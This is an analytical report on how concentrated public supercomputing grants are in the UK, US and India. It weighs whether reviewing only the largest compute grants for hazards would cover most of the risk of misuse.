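# Compute grant sizes and the case for reviewing only the largest: how concentrated public computing time is, and where the risk lies

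## How public programmes grant computing time and review requests

A compute grant, which many programmes call an allocation, is a fixed amount of computing time that a public programme gives to a research project, usually free or at a subsidised price. The project normally receives no money, only the right to run its software on a supercomputer until it has used its hours or reached its end date. Governments, research funders and the universities that host the machines give these grants because the hardware costs far more than most research groups can afford. In the United States, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy run large programmes, and the European Union runs one through its EuroHPC Joint Undertaking.

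For decades, public supercomputers mostly ran simulations, such as those of the weather or new materials. Many of the newer ones hold thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, and a project could use them to make something dangerous. It might do so on purpose, by adapting a model to help with a cyberattack or the design of a pathogen, or by accident. Reviewing every application closely would take a programme a great deal of work. Since a small share of projects tends to receive most of the hours, one option that takes less work is to review only the largest requests closely. Whether that is sensible depends on how unequal the grants are and how danger varies with their size. Very little research addresses this question directly, so most of the evidence comes from related subjects.

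### Units, size and use

Programmes count computing time by multiplying hardware by hours. A core-hour is one processor core used for one hour, a GPU-hour is one graphics processor for one hour, and a node-hour is one whole server for one hour. The conversion between these units depends on the machine. Each node on Isambard-AI, the UK's most powerful public system, has four GPUs, so a grant of 10,000 GPU-hours appears in the user's account as 2,500 node-hours (Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, *Accounting*). Programmes also change their units. IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre, switched from core-hours to node-hours with its 24th grant competition (*Resource Accounting Policy*). Some grants are set in money instead of hours. The British government's *Cloud access call* (2026) offered small and medium firms up to £400,000 of credit with commercial cloud providers, and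 the number of GPU-hours this buys depends on the provider's prices.

The size of a grant is a budget that the programme sets in advance. Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *How Isambard works* contrasts this with pay-as-you-go cloud computing, where customers are billed for what they use. Actual use often differs from the budget. Hours left over at the end of an Isambard project lapse. The system refuses to start a job that the remaining balance cannot cover, but it never stops a running one, so a project can also end slightly over budget. Recorded use can include hardware that did no computing. A job that occupies two of a node's four GPUs and all of its processor cores is charged for the whole node, and IT4Innovations charges for nodes from the moment a user holds them, even if they sit idle. A reviewer deciding on an application has only the requested size, because records of use become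 available later, to whoever monitors the machine.

A single grant can also cover many people. On Isambard, the project lead can invite collaborators, and every member can draw on the shared balance with no individual limit, though the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing shows the lead how much each member has used. The extreme case is a science gateway, a web service that runs many people's jobs under one compute grant. A large project in the records may therefore consist of many small users whom the programme never reviewed individually.

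### The UK AI Research Resource in 2026

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a group of publicly funded supercomputers for British universities, firms and public bodies. Drawing on the first official evaluation, Salmon (2026) reports in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* that the £250 million first stage paid for two machines, Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol. Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. The government has promised to make the programme twenty times larger by 2030. In October 2026 a new Cambridge machine, Zenith, replaced Dawn in the calls for applications. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, runs those calls with the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

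In mid-2026 applicants had three main routes to computing time, which the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing compares in *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. The table also includes what UKRI and the government publish about how requests on each route are reviewed.

| | Gateway | Rapid Access | AI Open Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours per project | up to 10,000 | up to 20,000 | 50,000 to 1,400,000 |
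| Time to use them | 3 months | 3 months | 6 or 12 months |
| Open to | universities, firms, other UK organisations | small and medium UK businesses | universities, firms, public bodies, in priority fields |
| Who reviews | one member of the delivery team | one member of the delivery team | other applicants |
| Ethics among the criteria | no | no | yes |
| Compliance or security details | collected, not scored | any concerns count as a criterion | collected, not scored |

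A full Gateway grant provides 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, enough to keep four or five GPUs running day and night. The largest possible grant is 140 times that size, and its 1.4 million GPU-hours over a year would keep about 160 of the machine's 5,448 GPUs running.

The Gateway route is for newcomers and for people who want to test their code before they ask for more computing time. One member of the delivery team gives each application a "light touch review", according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* page for the route. The reviewer considers whether the project fits the scope of AIRR and clearly explains what is new in its use of AI, whether it describes its outputs and who will benefit from them, and whether it supports the government's industrial strategy or other policy priorities. The team then sorts applications into three tiers and allocates hours from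 the top tier down, partly by lottery, with priority for people who have not used AIRR before. Successful applicants can expect access about a month after they apply.

The project lead's contract with an eligible organisation must outlast the project, and everyone on the team needs an official work email address that identifies them by name, so a Gmail address is not accepted. In this report, a "light check" means a short review of this kind, covering identity, eligibility and stated purpose, without expert reviewers. A project that has used more than 90% of its hours can ask once for half as much again, which raises the effective limit to 15,000 hours. A researcher may also submit any number of separate applications, as long as each stands alone.

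AI Open Access, which closed to applications on 17 July 2026, offered up to 8 million GPU-hours in total, enough for five projects at the maximum size or 160 at the minimum. An earlier UKRI call for mid-sized projects had the same minimum of 50,000 GPU-hours but a maximum of 150,000, so the maximum has since risen more than ninefold.

Under the rules of the *AI open access call* (2026), applicants reviewed one another, a method known as distributed peer review, which spares the funder the work of recruiting outside experts. Each applicant received up to five proposals from a pool other than their own, so that no one could gain by marking down a rival. Anyone who failed to deliver their reviews on time lost their own application. There were four criteria:

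- fit with the call's priority fields, and credible research outcomes;
- ambition or novelty, or an opportunity that would not exist without AIRR;
- previous use of GPUs, and evidence that the research now depends on having more of them;
- ethical or responsible research considerations, and how the team will manage them.

The fourth has no counterpart on the Gateway route. Reviewers gave each proposal a single rating of one to five stars covering all four, and wrote comments. The *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* (2026) advises at least 250 words of comments, and more for the largest proposals. Tiers and a partial lottery then determined the awards, as on the Gateway route, subject to a final decision by officials.

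### Due diligence on small and large grants

The security part of the application barely differs between the two routes. The Gateway page and UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* page for the larger call carry nearly the same paragraph on "trusted research and innovation", UKRI's programme for protecting sensitive research from theft and foreign interference. Applicants on both routes provide compliance information in a part of the form that assessors do not score. Officials may well read it separately, but the guidance for applicants does not explain what they look for or what would lead them to refuse.

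UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* page for Rapid Access, which gives firms up to 20,000 GPU-hours, has the reviewer check whether anyone has raised concerns about the project's compliance information. No other route lists this among its criteria, even for a university project seventy times as large.

UKRI bases its extra scrutiny on subject matter. Its *Trusted research and innovation* page promises "enhanced due diligence" for any work UKRI funds in the 17 areas of the economy that the National Security and Investment Act 2021 singles out, including artificial intelligence and synthetic biology. The page mentions no size threshold. It is unclear whether the promise covers AIRR, because the page concerns work that UKRI funds and an AIRR award comes with no funding.

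Once a project has been awarded computing time, the same rules apply to a Gateway user with 10,000 hours and a team with 1.4 million. Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Access Terms* limit users to the purpose described in their application, make them responsible for complying with export control and national security law, and hold them to the accuracy of their statements in any due diligence assessment. The centre can suspend anyone who seems to be breaking the terms and can pass project details to the government. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* requires users to log in through an approved institution, such as their university, and bans illegal activity and work outside the scope of the award. Most of these rules place the duty on the user, so they give the centre grounds to act after it finds a problem but do less to help it find one.

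### Merit review and hazard review

Merit review judges whether a project is good science and needs the compute requested, while hazard review judges whether the project or its users could cause serious harm, intentionally or by accident. A project can do well in merit review and badly in hazard review. For example, peer reviewers might give five stars to a well-designed model for predicting how mutations change a virus, but that model would be more worrying than a badly designed one because it would work.

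AIRR gives larger requests closer merit review. One official assesses a request for 10,000 GPU-hours on three questions about scope, outputs and policy. Researchers review requests above 50,000 GPU-hours, which also require a longer written assessment and evidence of earlier work on GPUs. The reason is that a poor project with 1.4 million GPU-hours wastes 140 times as much scarce computing time as a poor Gateway project with 10,000.

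Hazard review does not increase with grant size in the same way. The closest thing to it is the ethics criterion, which applies only to the larger call. Applicants write that part of the proposal themselves, peers who may work in distant fields judge it, and the result is combined with novelty and need in an overall rating. The guidance has no separate question about misuse or security. Such a criterion will sometimes catch an honest team that has not thought about its risks, but it is a weak defence against a dishonest team, which can also write a good paragraph on ethics. The requirement of previous GPU use may incidentally do more for security, since it makes it harder for someone with no track record to start with the largest grants.

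When a programme reads its largest applications most carefully, that is poor evidence that it has checked them for danger. At least in the British case, reviewing only the largest grants for hazards would be a new task rather than a small extension of existing reviews.

### Two claims about where the risk lies

A programme that wanted to add hazard review would have to choose a review threshold, the grant size above which full review applies. Grants above the threshold form the top tier. One view is that close review of this tier would cover most of the risk with little effort. This argument depends on grant sizes having a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few very large grants make up much of the total. A coverage curve shows the share of a programme's granted compute held by its largest 1%, 5% or 10% of grants.

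The opposing view is that the main gap in oversight is the many small, lightly checked grants. Some dangerous work may need little compute, and a person with something to hide has good reason to apply for the grants that get the least review.

Much of the disagreement is about the value of the risk exponent, β, in a model that assumes a grant's expected harm is proportional to its size raised to the power β. If β is 1, harm rises in proportion to size, and the largest possible AIRR grant carries 140 times the expected harm of a Gateway grant. If β is 0.5, the ratio is about 12, and if β is 0, size makes no difference. In a hypothetical programme with one grant of 1.4 million GPU-hours and a hundred of 10,000, reviewing the largest grant covers 58% of the expected harm if β is 1, about 11% if β is 0.5, and 1% if β is 0. The coverage curve is the same in all three cases, so allocation records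 alone cannot determine β.

Several prominent authors come close to defending these claims, though none defends either in quite this form. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that the amount of compute used to train a general-purpose AI model is a good first filter for deciding which models deserve a regulator's attention, but should not be the sole basis for deciding which safeguards a model needs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Tim Fist, Janet Egan and colleagues, applies the idea to companies that rent out computing power, which would have to identify customers who buy it on the scale that the most advanced models require.

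Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) calls the link between compute and risk uncertain and fast-changing. Small models now outperform much larger ones from a few years earlier, and techniques applied after training can improve a model with little extra compute.

These papers are about models and cloud customers, and their arguments do not carry over easily to public grants. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. If each GPU on Isambard-AI sustains around 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second (an assumption, roughly 40% of the chip's peak), the largest AIRR grant comes to about 2 × 10²⁴, a fifth of that level. No single grant from these three routes would therefore reach a threshold built for frontier models, and a case for reviewing the top tier has to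 rest on dangers that arise at smaller scales. Hooker's argument also has limits here. It gives reason to doubt that β is close to 1, but a weak link between size and risk would not make small grants more dangerous than large ones unless they attracted worse users or were so numerous that their risks added up.

A programme that does not know β can hedge by also fully reviewing a few grants picked at random, whatever their size. But its screening does not cover compute obtained elsewhere. Salmon reports an estimate by the consultancy Technopolis that national programmes meet only about 15% of British demand for advanced compute, so an applicant who fears a close review of a public grant may be able to rent computing time from another provider.

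## How US research computing time was divided among grants, 2011 to 2023

Two programmes funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF) have published enough data to show how unequal compute grants are. XSEDE, the Extreme Science and Engineering Discovery Environment, allocated time on supercomputers at US universities and research centres from 2011 to August 2022, and its successor, ACCESS, took over that September. Both mainly served academic researchers running simulations on ordinary processors, so their records are a better guide to large general-purpose programmes than to those built for AI.

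### The coverage curve

*A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (Simakov, White and colleagues, 2018) summarises the grants that XSEDE awarded between July 2011 and December 2016. The team, at the University at Buffalo, used XDMoD, a monitoring tool that combines the programme's database of awards with each machine's records of the jobs it ran. This let them compare the hours a project received with the hours it used. They left out awards from 2017 because projects that had just started would have appeared to leave most of their hours unused.

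The 13,226 grants totaled 7.9 billion hours, nearly all of them core-hours. The percentages in the table were calculated for this report from the paper's totals and rates of use. The first three rows overlap, since the top 5% includes the top 1%.

| Grants by size | Number | Core-hours granted (millions) | Share of hours granted | Share of hours used | Grants never used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
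| Top 1% | 133 | 2,816 | 36% | 39% | 0 |
| Top 5% | 662 | 5,470 | 69% | 75% | 3 |
| Top 25% | 3,525 | 7,441 | 94% | 97% | 594 |
| Bottom 25% | 3,512 | 49 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1,923 |
| All | 13,226 | 7,921 | 100% | 100% | 4,688 |

The median grant was 50,000 core-hours, enough to keep about six processor cores busy for a year. The median in the top 1% was 17.1 million core-hours, enough to keep nearly 2,000 cores busy for a year. The 9,701 grants outside the top 25% together received 6% of the hours.

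These figures give some support to reviewing only the largest grants, but more than a handful would need review. Even if harm rises in proportion to grant size (β = 1), the assumption that most favours this approach, reviewing the top 1% of grants would have covered only 36% of the expected harm. Covering half would have taken at most about 360 reviews, and covering 69% would have taken 662, or about 120 a year.

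The shape of the curve also depends on what counts as a grant. Simakov and colleagues count each combination of a project and a machine, so a project with time on three machines appears as three smaller grants. This probably makes the hours look more evenly spread than they were. But renewals and supplements seem to add to an existing entry, so a project that renewed its time on one machine every year would appear as a single very large grant, even though the programme had made several smaller decisions about it.

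A core-hour also provided less computing on some machines than on others. Kraken, a supercomputer in Tennessee that closed in 2014, accounted for 6% of the grants but 25% of the hours. In one test, a common molecular simulation program ran 50% faster per core on Stampede, a newer machine in Texas, than on Kraken. The curve therefore somewhat overstates how much computing the largest early grants provided.

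Public records would allow a more exact answer. *XSEDE* (Towns 2023) provides the programme's award data from 2004 to August 2022, including each project's lead researcher, title, abstract, dates, and hours received and used. A researcher could use this data to rank whole projects, or people, instead of project-machine pairs. The abstracts would also show which subjects the small grants covered. If β is low, those subjects matter more for hazard review than the size of the grants.

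### How many grants the review board read

Researchers who wanted large amounts of XSEDE time had to write a detailed proposal of several pages, which a board judged at one of its quarterly meetings. *Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage* (White, DeLeon and colleagues, 2024) describes this process and reports that most of the programme's hours were awarded this way. Simakov and colleagues give no single figure for what the board reviewed, but they break the grants down by type. Three types, labelled Research, XRAC and TRAC, appear to be the ones that went through the board or its predecessor.

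Together these three types make up 4,134 grants and 7,017 million core-hours, about 31% of the grants and 90% of the compute. The compute share is approximate because the paper's totals differ. The breakdown by type adds up to 13,524 grants and 7,731 million core-hours, while the breakdown by size adds up to 13,226 grants and 7,921 million core-hours. The board's share of compute is 91% using the first total and 89% using the second. Some of the extra grants in the breakdown by type may belong to projects that changed type and were counted twice.

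XSEDE therefore shows that a programme can have experts review about nine-tenths of its compute, but its board had to review many relatively small grants to do so. Half of the grants it reviewed were no larger than about 500,000 core-hours, while the median grant in the top 1% was 34 times that size. The board reviewed six times as many grants as there were in the top 5%, and the grants it reviewed held about 20 percentage points more of the compute. The work involved was less than six times as great, because one proposal could request time on several machines and so lead to several grants.

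As in the British case, reviewers assessed merit, not hazard. ACCESS has an equivalent process. Deems (2026), who used to lead its allocations, tells applicants in *Leveraging National Supercomputing Resources for Research and Education* that the programmes "are not re-reviewing your funded research activities" and that they should concentrate on justifying the computing they need.

About 9,400 grants fell outside the three types. Most were Startup grants, for researchers who were new to the machines, or grants to Campus Champions, university staff who help their colleagues get started. The typical grant of either kind was 50,000 core-hours. A few grants were much larger. XSEDE staff, for example, held 39 grants in a category of their own, averaging 1.8 million core-hours, about the same as the average XRAC grant. A programme that uses grant type to decide which applications its board reviews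 can therefore miss some of its largest users, while a size threshold would include them.

### The 73:27 ratio

According to the summary of Simakov and colleagues' study, 27% of XSEDE projects accounted for 73% of use. This figure is easy to misread as a point on the coverage curve, which would make XSEDE look far less concentrated than it does in the table above.

The authors instead ranked projects by depth, their term for the number of processor cores in a project's single largest job, to find out how much of the workload needed a very large machine. They looked for the depth at which the share of projects at or below it matched the share of use above it, and found it at 1,023 cores. Projects that had run a larger job made up 27% of all projects and used 73% of the core-hours.

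A project that runs a million small jobs ranks near the bottom on this measure, however many hours it uses in total. Ranking projects by total use would put at least as many hours in the top 27% as any other ranking, so 73% is a minimum. The real figure was probably above 90%. The table's "top 25%" row contains 27% of the grants, which held 94% of the hours. The row exceeds 25% probably because many grants of the same round size fell on the cut-off.

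From year to year the ratio stayed between 72:28 and 77:23, but the depth at which it occurred fell from 1,019 cores in 2011 to 538 in 2017, partly because individual cores had become faster. If XSEDE had set a fixed threshold in 2011 and looked closely at every project that ran jobs on more than 1,000 cores, the rule would have covered a shrinking part of the workload.

### Users and project leaders under ACCESS

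White and colleagues ranked people by their total use over the first 16 months of ACCESS (September 2022 to December 2023). They looked at batch jobs, which users submit to a queue and which made up more than 95% of the computing in 2023. The remainder ran on a cloud system, where use was spread more evenly across the types of grant. To compare machines, they converted all use into credits. One credit equals one core-hour on Expanse, a supercomputer in San Diego. The operators of each other machine set the rate for converting its use into credits.

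About 10% of users consumed about 90% of the compute. Jobs run under the top 10% of principal investigators, the researchers who lead projects, accounted for just under 80%. The investigator figure is more relevant to reviewing grants, since most investigators led one project. It is also consistent with the XSEDE curve. The table has no row for the top 10%, but because each grant in the ranking is no larger than the one before it, the top 10% of XSEDE grants must have held at least 75% of the hours granted.

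The gap between the two figures probably arises because one or two members of a research group run most of its jobs, while several others run very few. This matters for screening because ACCESS projects, like those on Isambard, can add users after approval, as Deems notes. The average group has also grown, since the number of active users rose steadily over the ten years to 2023 while the number of active investigators stayed flat. White and colleagues attribute most of the growth to graduate students. XSEDE required every new user to state their academic status, but ACCESS made this optional, so its records contain less information about who the additional users are.

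It has also become more common for one investigator to hold several grants. XSEDE allowed each person only one grant of each type, and ACCESS dropped that limit. The largest ACCESS grants, called Maximize, are for projects that need more than 3 million credits, the upper limit for the next type down (ACCESS, *Project Types*). One round of Maximize applications drew 91 proposals from 58 investigators (ACCESS, 2024). Ranking individual grants would understate the total compute that some of these researchers control. However, the number of proposals is small for a programme of this size, and a board already reads them all, so checking each one for hazards would add only modestly to the review.

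Computing time was even more concentrated on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Summit was one of the Department of Energy's largest machines and was meant for projects too big to run elsewhere. Wilkinson, Maheshwari and Ferreira da Silva (2022), in *Unveiling User Behavior on Summit Login Nodes as a User*, recorded its job queue every hour throughout 2020 and 2021. Of the 1,967 users they saw, 29 submitted more than half of the jobs, and those jobs used over 82% of the node-hours. Hourly snapshots can miss short jobs, which would exaggerate the share of people who run long ones. Even so, a programme that gives out time on a machine like Summit could probably cover most of its compute by closely reviewing a few dozen people.

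More recent ACCESS figures do not show how use was divided. ACCESS's *Impact* (2026) reports 9.7 billion processor hours from the launch to June 2026, and 58,952 people who had held an allocation. Just over 4,000 researchers on about 2,000 projects ran jobs in an average month. It also reports a 900% increase in AI-related project activity. If AI projects need more or less compute than simulations, the 2023 percentages may already be out of date.

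### Unused grants and overruns

Simakov and colleagues also report in their summary that only 10% of allocations went unused, but this is a share of hours. Of the grants themselves, 35% were never used, including more than half of those in the bottom 25% and 77% of those for Campus Champions. Everyone in the top 1% used at least some of their time.

The unused grants averaged about 74,000 core-hours and together made up only around 4% of the hours granted. If XSEDE had checked projects for hazards only once they ran their first job, it would have done about a third fewer checks and still covered about 96% of the compute. Checking the small grants that nobody reviewed closely also looks more manageable if only used grants are counted. Outside the three board-reviewed types, about 5,100 grants were used over five and a half years, or roughly 930 a year.

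The problem of idle grants seems to have grown since then. According to ACCESS's *EC+ Quarterly Meeting Notes*, the programme's leaders, planning for its fifth year, discussed a widening gap between the number of open projects and actual use, with more projects having used nothing. One participant thought that people had probably used more of their computing time under XSEDE because it was harder to get. An easier application process attracts people who then do not know how to begin. The number of open grants is therefore an increasingly poor guide to how many projects a programme concerned about misuse needs to worry about.

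Some projects used far more computing time than they were granted. One grant of 3 million core-hours on the Open Science Grid, a network that spreads small jobs across many sites, overran by more than 2,000%, which implies it used over 60 million core-hours, about three times the average grant in the top 1%. Simakov and colleagues suggest that the site's policies allowed users to exceed their limit. Under a threshold based on requested time, this project would have counted as a twentieth of its real size. The depth ranking would have been even less accurate, because every job on that network ran on a single core.

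The obvious remedy is to have the machine enforce the limit, as Isambard-AI does. A site that prefers flexibility could instead require a new review once a project has used some multiple of its grant. Either approach requires someone to monitor use after the award.

Some computing does not appear in job records. On Summit, Wilkinson and colleagues found 41 people who never submitted a job to the queue and ran their programs only on the login nodes, the shared servers where users are supposed to prepare their work. Two other users took up half of the GPU capacity on those servers for about 84 hours by restarting their sessions whenever they reached a time limit. These amounts were tiny compared with Summit as a whole, and nothing suggests that the work was dangerous.

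### Science gateways

White and colleagues counted 35,185 people who ran batch jobs through 25 science gateways in the first 16 months of ACCESS, compared with 11,524 who submitted jobs directly. The gateways used 3% of the compute.

Gateway users averaged about 3,500 credits each, roughly a hundredth of the average for direct users. The real figure is lower, because 13 of the 25 gateways did not report who their users were. White and colleagues also note that someone who used two gateways counts as two people, which lowers the calculated average.

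In the calculation that 10% of users consumed 90% of the compute, each gateway counts as one user. Excluding the gateways makes the curve slightly less steep, but not by enough to change the conclusion. Gateways still matter a great deal for knowing who uses the compute, since most of the people who ran jobs on these machines never applied for a grant.

Two services dominated gateway use. I-TASSER, which predicts the structure of proteins, had 17,577 users and ran 76% of all gateway jobs. Cipres, which biologists use to reconstruct evolutionary trees, had 12,180 users. Biology accounted for 93% of gateway jobs overall. This does not make gateways especially dangerous, because their users choose from a limited set of software. Simakov and colleagues found that gateway jobs under XSEDE covered a narrower range of applications and scientific fields than direct use did. A hazard reviewer could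 therefore learn a lot about what thousands of people can do by examining the gateway once. Identifying those people would be a separate task that only the gateway's operators could do.

The number of such services is growing, and Deems counted more than 40 active gateways in January 2026. He also lists two newer services, at Purdue and Indiana universities, that let people use large language models running on the programme's machines. A language model can help with a much wider range of tasks than a tool for building evolutionary trees, so reviewers would learn less about what its users might do by reviewing the service once.

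Even direct accounts may no longer correspond to one person's work. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) examined a research cluster at Harvard where some people use AI coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, to write and run programs. Agents made up 19.5% of the users in the comparison but submitted 55.8% of the jobs and used 42.7% of the GPU-hours. The data come from a single university, and heavy users may be quicker to adopt agents, but the results suggest that the number of jobs under an account is becoming a weaker sign of how many people use it or how skilled they are.

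### What the largest grants ran

Simakov and colleagues compared people working under the top 1% of grants with XSEDE users in general and found that their jobs were similar in size and length. The average job used 136 cores in the top 1% and 88 across the whole programme, and it lasted a little over three hours in both groups. Holders of large grants used more compute mostly because they ran many more jobs, rather than much larger ones.

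They were also more likely to run well-known community codes, which many research groups share, including WRF and ARPS for weather, NAMD for the movement of molecules and MILC for particle physics. Other users more often ran programs they had written themselves or that the monitoring system could not identify.

This makes the top tier easier to review than its size suggests. An expert who sees that a project used 20 million core-hours on a weather model can be fairly confident about what it was doing. A program's name is not always so informative, since NAMD can simulate a harmless protein or a toxin and the job record looks the same. Home-made programs are more common among small grants, so a reviewer would have to rely more on the applicant's description.

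GPUs were still a small part of ACCESS in 2023, although their share of use had tripled in three years. White and colleagues found that Python programs made up a rapidly growing share of GPU use, which they think is mostly due to AI tools such as PyTorch. Whatever the size of an AI project, a record that it ran Python does not show whether it was training a model to read medical scans or to write malicious software.

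Choosing projects by subject would produce a very different list from choosing them by size. Biology had 2,537 XSEDE grants, almost four times as many as the top 5% by size, and its median grant was 50,000 core-hours, the same as for the whole programme. Reviewers concerned mainly about biological misuse would therefore find most of the relevant grants among the small ones. They could narrow the list by topic, but narrowing it by raising the size threshold would mean assuming that larger projects are riskier.

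### Whether the same projects stay at the top

*Longitudinal user and usage patterns in the XSEDE user community* (Hart, 2012) found that the group of users who dominated the machines changed much more than people had commonly assumed, although large users had some tendency to remain large. Total use looked stable from year to year partly because new heavy users replaced old ones. If the largest users had stayed the same, a programme could have reviewed each of them thoroughly once and then only checked for changes.

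*Measuring XSEDE* (Hart, 2022) compared XSEDE with its predecessor, TeraGrid. Many individuals still used the machines only briefly, but a growing share of projects showed signs of sustained use. Reviewers of the largest grants could therefore expect a mix of returning projects, which they could check quickly, and new ones that needed a full review.

In Hart's earlier study, small projects were more often short-lived. Many would have finished before a programme noticed something odd in its annual records. For small grants, a check before the first job or monitoring during the project is therefore more likely to prevent harm than an audit at the end of the year.

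## How compute is divided in programmes built for AI

The largest 1% of XSEDE grants held 36% of the hours, but most of those hours went to simulations on ordinary processors. A programme built for AI could be more unequal, because training a large model from scratch uses thousands of GPUs for months, while adapting an existing one may take a handful of GPUs for a few days. India's programme was far more concentrated than XSEDE in its first year, though the gap seems to have narrowed since. For most other AI programmes, the published summaries give only totals and numbers of projects, which are not enough to draw a coverage curve.

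### India in 2025

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about ₹104 billion over five years. The Mission approves users and pays part of their bill for renting GPUs from private cloud companies at agreed prices. It owns few GPUs itself.

In 2025, when the IndiaAI subsidy scheme was new, it had allocated 4,423 GPUs, according to *IndiaAI allocates Rs 111 crore in GPU subsidies*, a news report reposted on an online forum. Sarvam, a start-up that the government had chosen to build an Indian large language model, received 4,096, or 93%. It also received ₹987 million of the ₹1,119 million in subsidies, or 88%, as Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* confirms. A user at a government institution received more than ₹110 million across several allocations. Together, the two received about 98% of the subsidies.

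Some of the other grants were tiny. One researcher's entire project cost ₹284, and a start-up founder's cost ₹341. The larger sum buys about two hours on an H100, the type of GPU that Sarvam received.

Counting GPUs is a crude measure of compute because it treats a GPU lent for two hours the same as one lent for six months. Sarvam had its GPUs for six months, according to Indian Startup News' *Sarvam AI to receive access to more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs*, which works out at about 17.9 million GPU-hours. The project's cost supports this estimate. It was ₹2.47 billion, or about ₹138 per GPU-hour, close to the ₹134 that the website veda.ng gives as the lowest price bid for an H100 on a one-month contract. Unless other users kept the remaining 327 GPUs for at least six months on average, Sarvam's share of the GPU-hours was higher than its 93% share of the GPUs.

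Sarvam's share was bound to fall as the programme grew. The government had already picked three more start-ups to build large models, and Outlook Business expected each to receive a similar number of GPUs. If each had received 4,096, Sarvam's share would have dropped to 25%, but the four companies together would have held 98%. Reviewing all four would have covered a slightly larger share of the programme's compute than reviewing Sarvam alone would have before the expansion.

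### India in 2026

BharatGen, a non-profit based at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay that builds models for Indian languages, soon overtook Sarvam as the largest recipient. In September 2025 the government awarded BharatGen ₹9.9 billion of a ₹15 billion funding round (Agarwal, 2025, *IndiaAI Mission grants Rs 1,500 cr boost*). The award was to include 13,642 GPUs for a year, according to *BharatGen tops Indian AI funding with Rs 9.88 billion government support*. That would be about 120 million GPU-hours, nearly seven times Sarvam's original grant.

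The number of projects also grew. By March 2026 the Mission had approved 190, a minister told the lower house of parliament. Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026) reports that 78 were with government bodies, 76 with start-ups and other small firms, 27 with academics and researchers, and nine with students or early-stage researchers. These counts show who had access, but not how many GPUs each project received.

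Subsidies show the division better. The Mission's public ledger, IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users*, showed total subsidies of about ₹13.3 billion in May 2026, twelve times the 2025 figure. Sarvam's original subsidy would be 7% of this, or 19% if the government later raised it to cover the full bill. However, Takshashila's *India AI Mission* (2026), a budget analysis from February, found that more than 85% of the compute subsidy had gone to Indian generative AI models. The government had chosen twelve organisations to build such models, according to *Democratising AI in India* (2026), a background paper from its press office, PIB. If those twelve received the 85%, and each counts as one project, about 6% of projects received more than 85% of the subsidy.

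This probably overstates their share of the compute, because the rate of subsidy varies. Outlook Business reports that model builders can have their whole training bill paid, while other users get 40%. If all users were subsidised at these rates, the model builders' 85% of the subsidy would correspond to about 69% of the compute, measured by price. That is very close to XSEDE, where the top 5% of grants accounted for 69% of the hours. If model builders had also received only 40%, as Sarvam did at first, their share of the compute would be the same as their share of the subsidy, so the actual figure for India is probably between 69% and about 85%. India's programme in 2026 was therefore probably at least as concentrated as XSEDE, but much less concentrated than it had been a year earlier.

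The division among model builders was also unequal. Tarry Singh, who runs an AI consultancy, writes in *IndiaAI's Absorption Ceiling* (2026) that BharatGen's allocation had reached ₹10.6 billion, about four times the next highest. He points out that this is a commitment to pay as BharatGen reaches milestones, and that much of it has not yet been paid. Most of the total subsidy must also have been promised rather than paid. Takshashila describes more than ₹11 billion as disbursed, but veda.ng cites a parliamentary answer showing that the Mission had received only ₹4 billion for all its activities by 9 February 2026.

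GPU-hours would be a better measure than money, but the official total is inconsistent with the other figures. In July 2026 the government told parliament that it had sanctioned 9.318 million GPU-hours for 237 projects (ANI, *IndiaAI Mission*, 2026), and it repeated the number in August. This is about half of what Sarvam alone should have received in 2025. It is also far too low to match the subsidies in the ledger, which divided by this total come to more than ₹1,400 per GPU-hour, when an H100 costs about ₹150 per hour. The total probably leaves out most of the computing time for the large models, or counts only part of each grant, so any coverage figure that used it as the denominator would be meaningless.

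A researcher could draw a proper curve from the ledger itself. It has a row for each grant, with columns for the number and type of GPUs, the length of the project, the bill and the subsidy. The researcher could multiply the number of GPUs by the project's length to get its GPU-hours, then rank the projects.

A complete list of grants would still not show who was using the hardware. According to an Economic Times report cited by veda.ng, cloud companies had committed 33,099 GPUs to the scheme, and the Mission had assigned 12,638 of them to users, who were running 7,418. The 12,638 assigned to all users is fewer than the 13,642 announced for BharatGen alone, so if the figures date from after BharatGen's award, it cannot yet have received all its GPUs. A delay in one grant this large could change India's curve a great deal, whereas ignoring XSEDE's unused grants hardly changed its curve because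 most of them were small.

### India's threshold of 5,000 GPU-hours

India already has a review threshold. IndiaAI's compute portal verifies each user's identity and eligibility, then automatically approves requests for less than 5,000 GPU-hours, which would keep one GPU running for about seven months. Larger requests go to a committee. Requests below the threshold get an even lighter check than those made through the UK's Gateway route, where an official reads a description of the project.

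The threshold is low enough that the committee reviews requests for nearly all the compute. A thousand automatic approvals, each just under the limit, would total only about 5 million GPU-hours, or 28% of Sarvam's first grant, and the programme had fewer than 250 approved projects of any size in mid-2026.

It is unclear whether the committee also catches dangerous projects. Applicants must describe their technical approach, expected impact and cost. The portal's explanation of how it allocates GPUs covers eligibility, hours and subsidy, but not misuse. Its answer about security includes a promise of regular audits and controls on who can log in, but these may be aimed mainly at outsiders. As in Britain, larger requests get more attention, but not necessarily a hazard review.

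### Training, fine-tuning and inference

The split between a few huge grants and many small ones partly reflects what people do with AI models. Training a model from scratch takes far more compute than fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a particular purpose. Running a finished model, called inference, can take very little compute or a great deal, depending on how many people use it.

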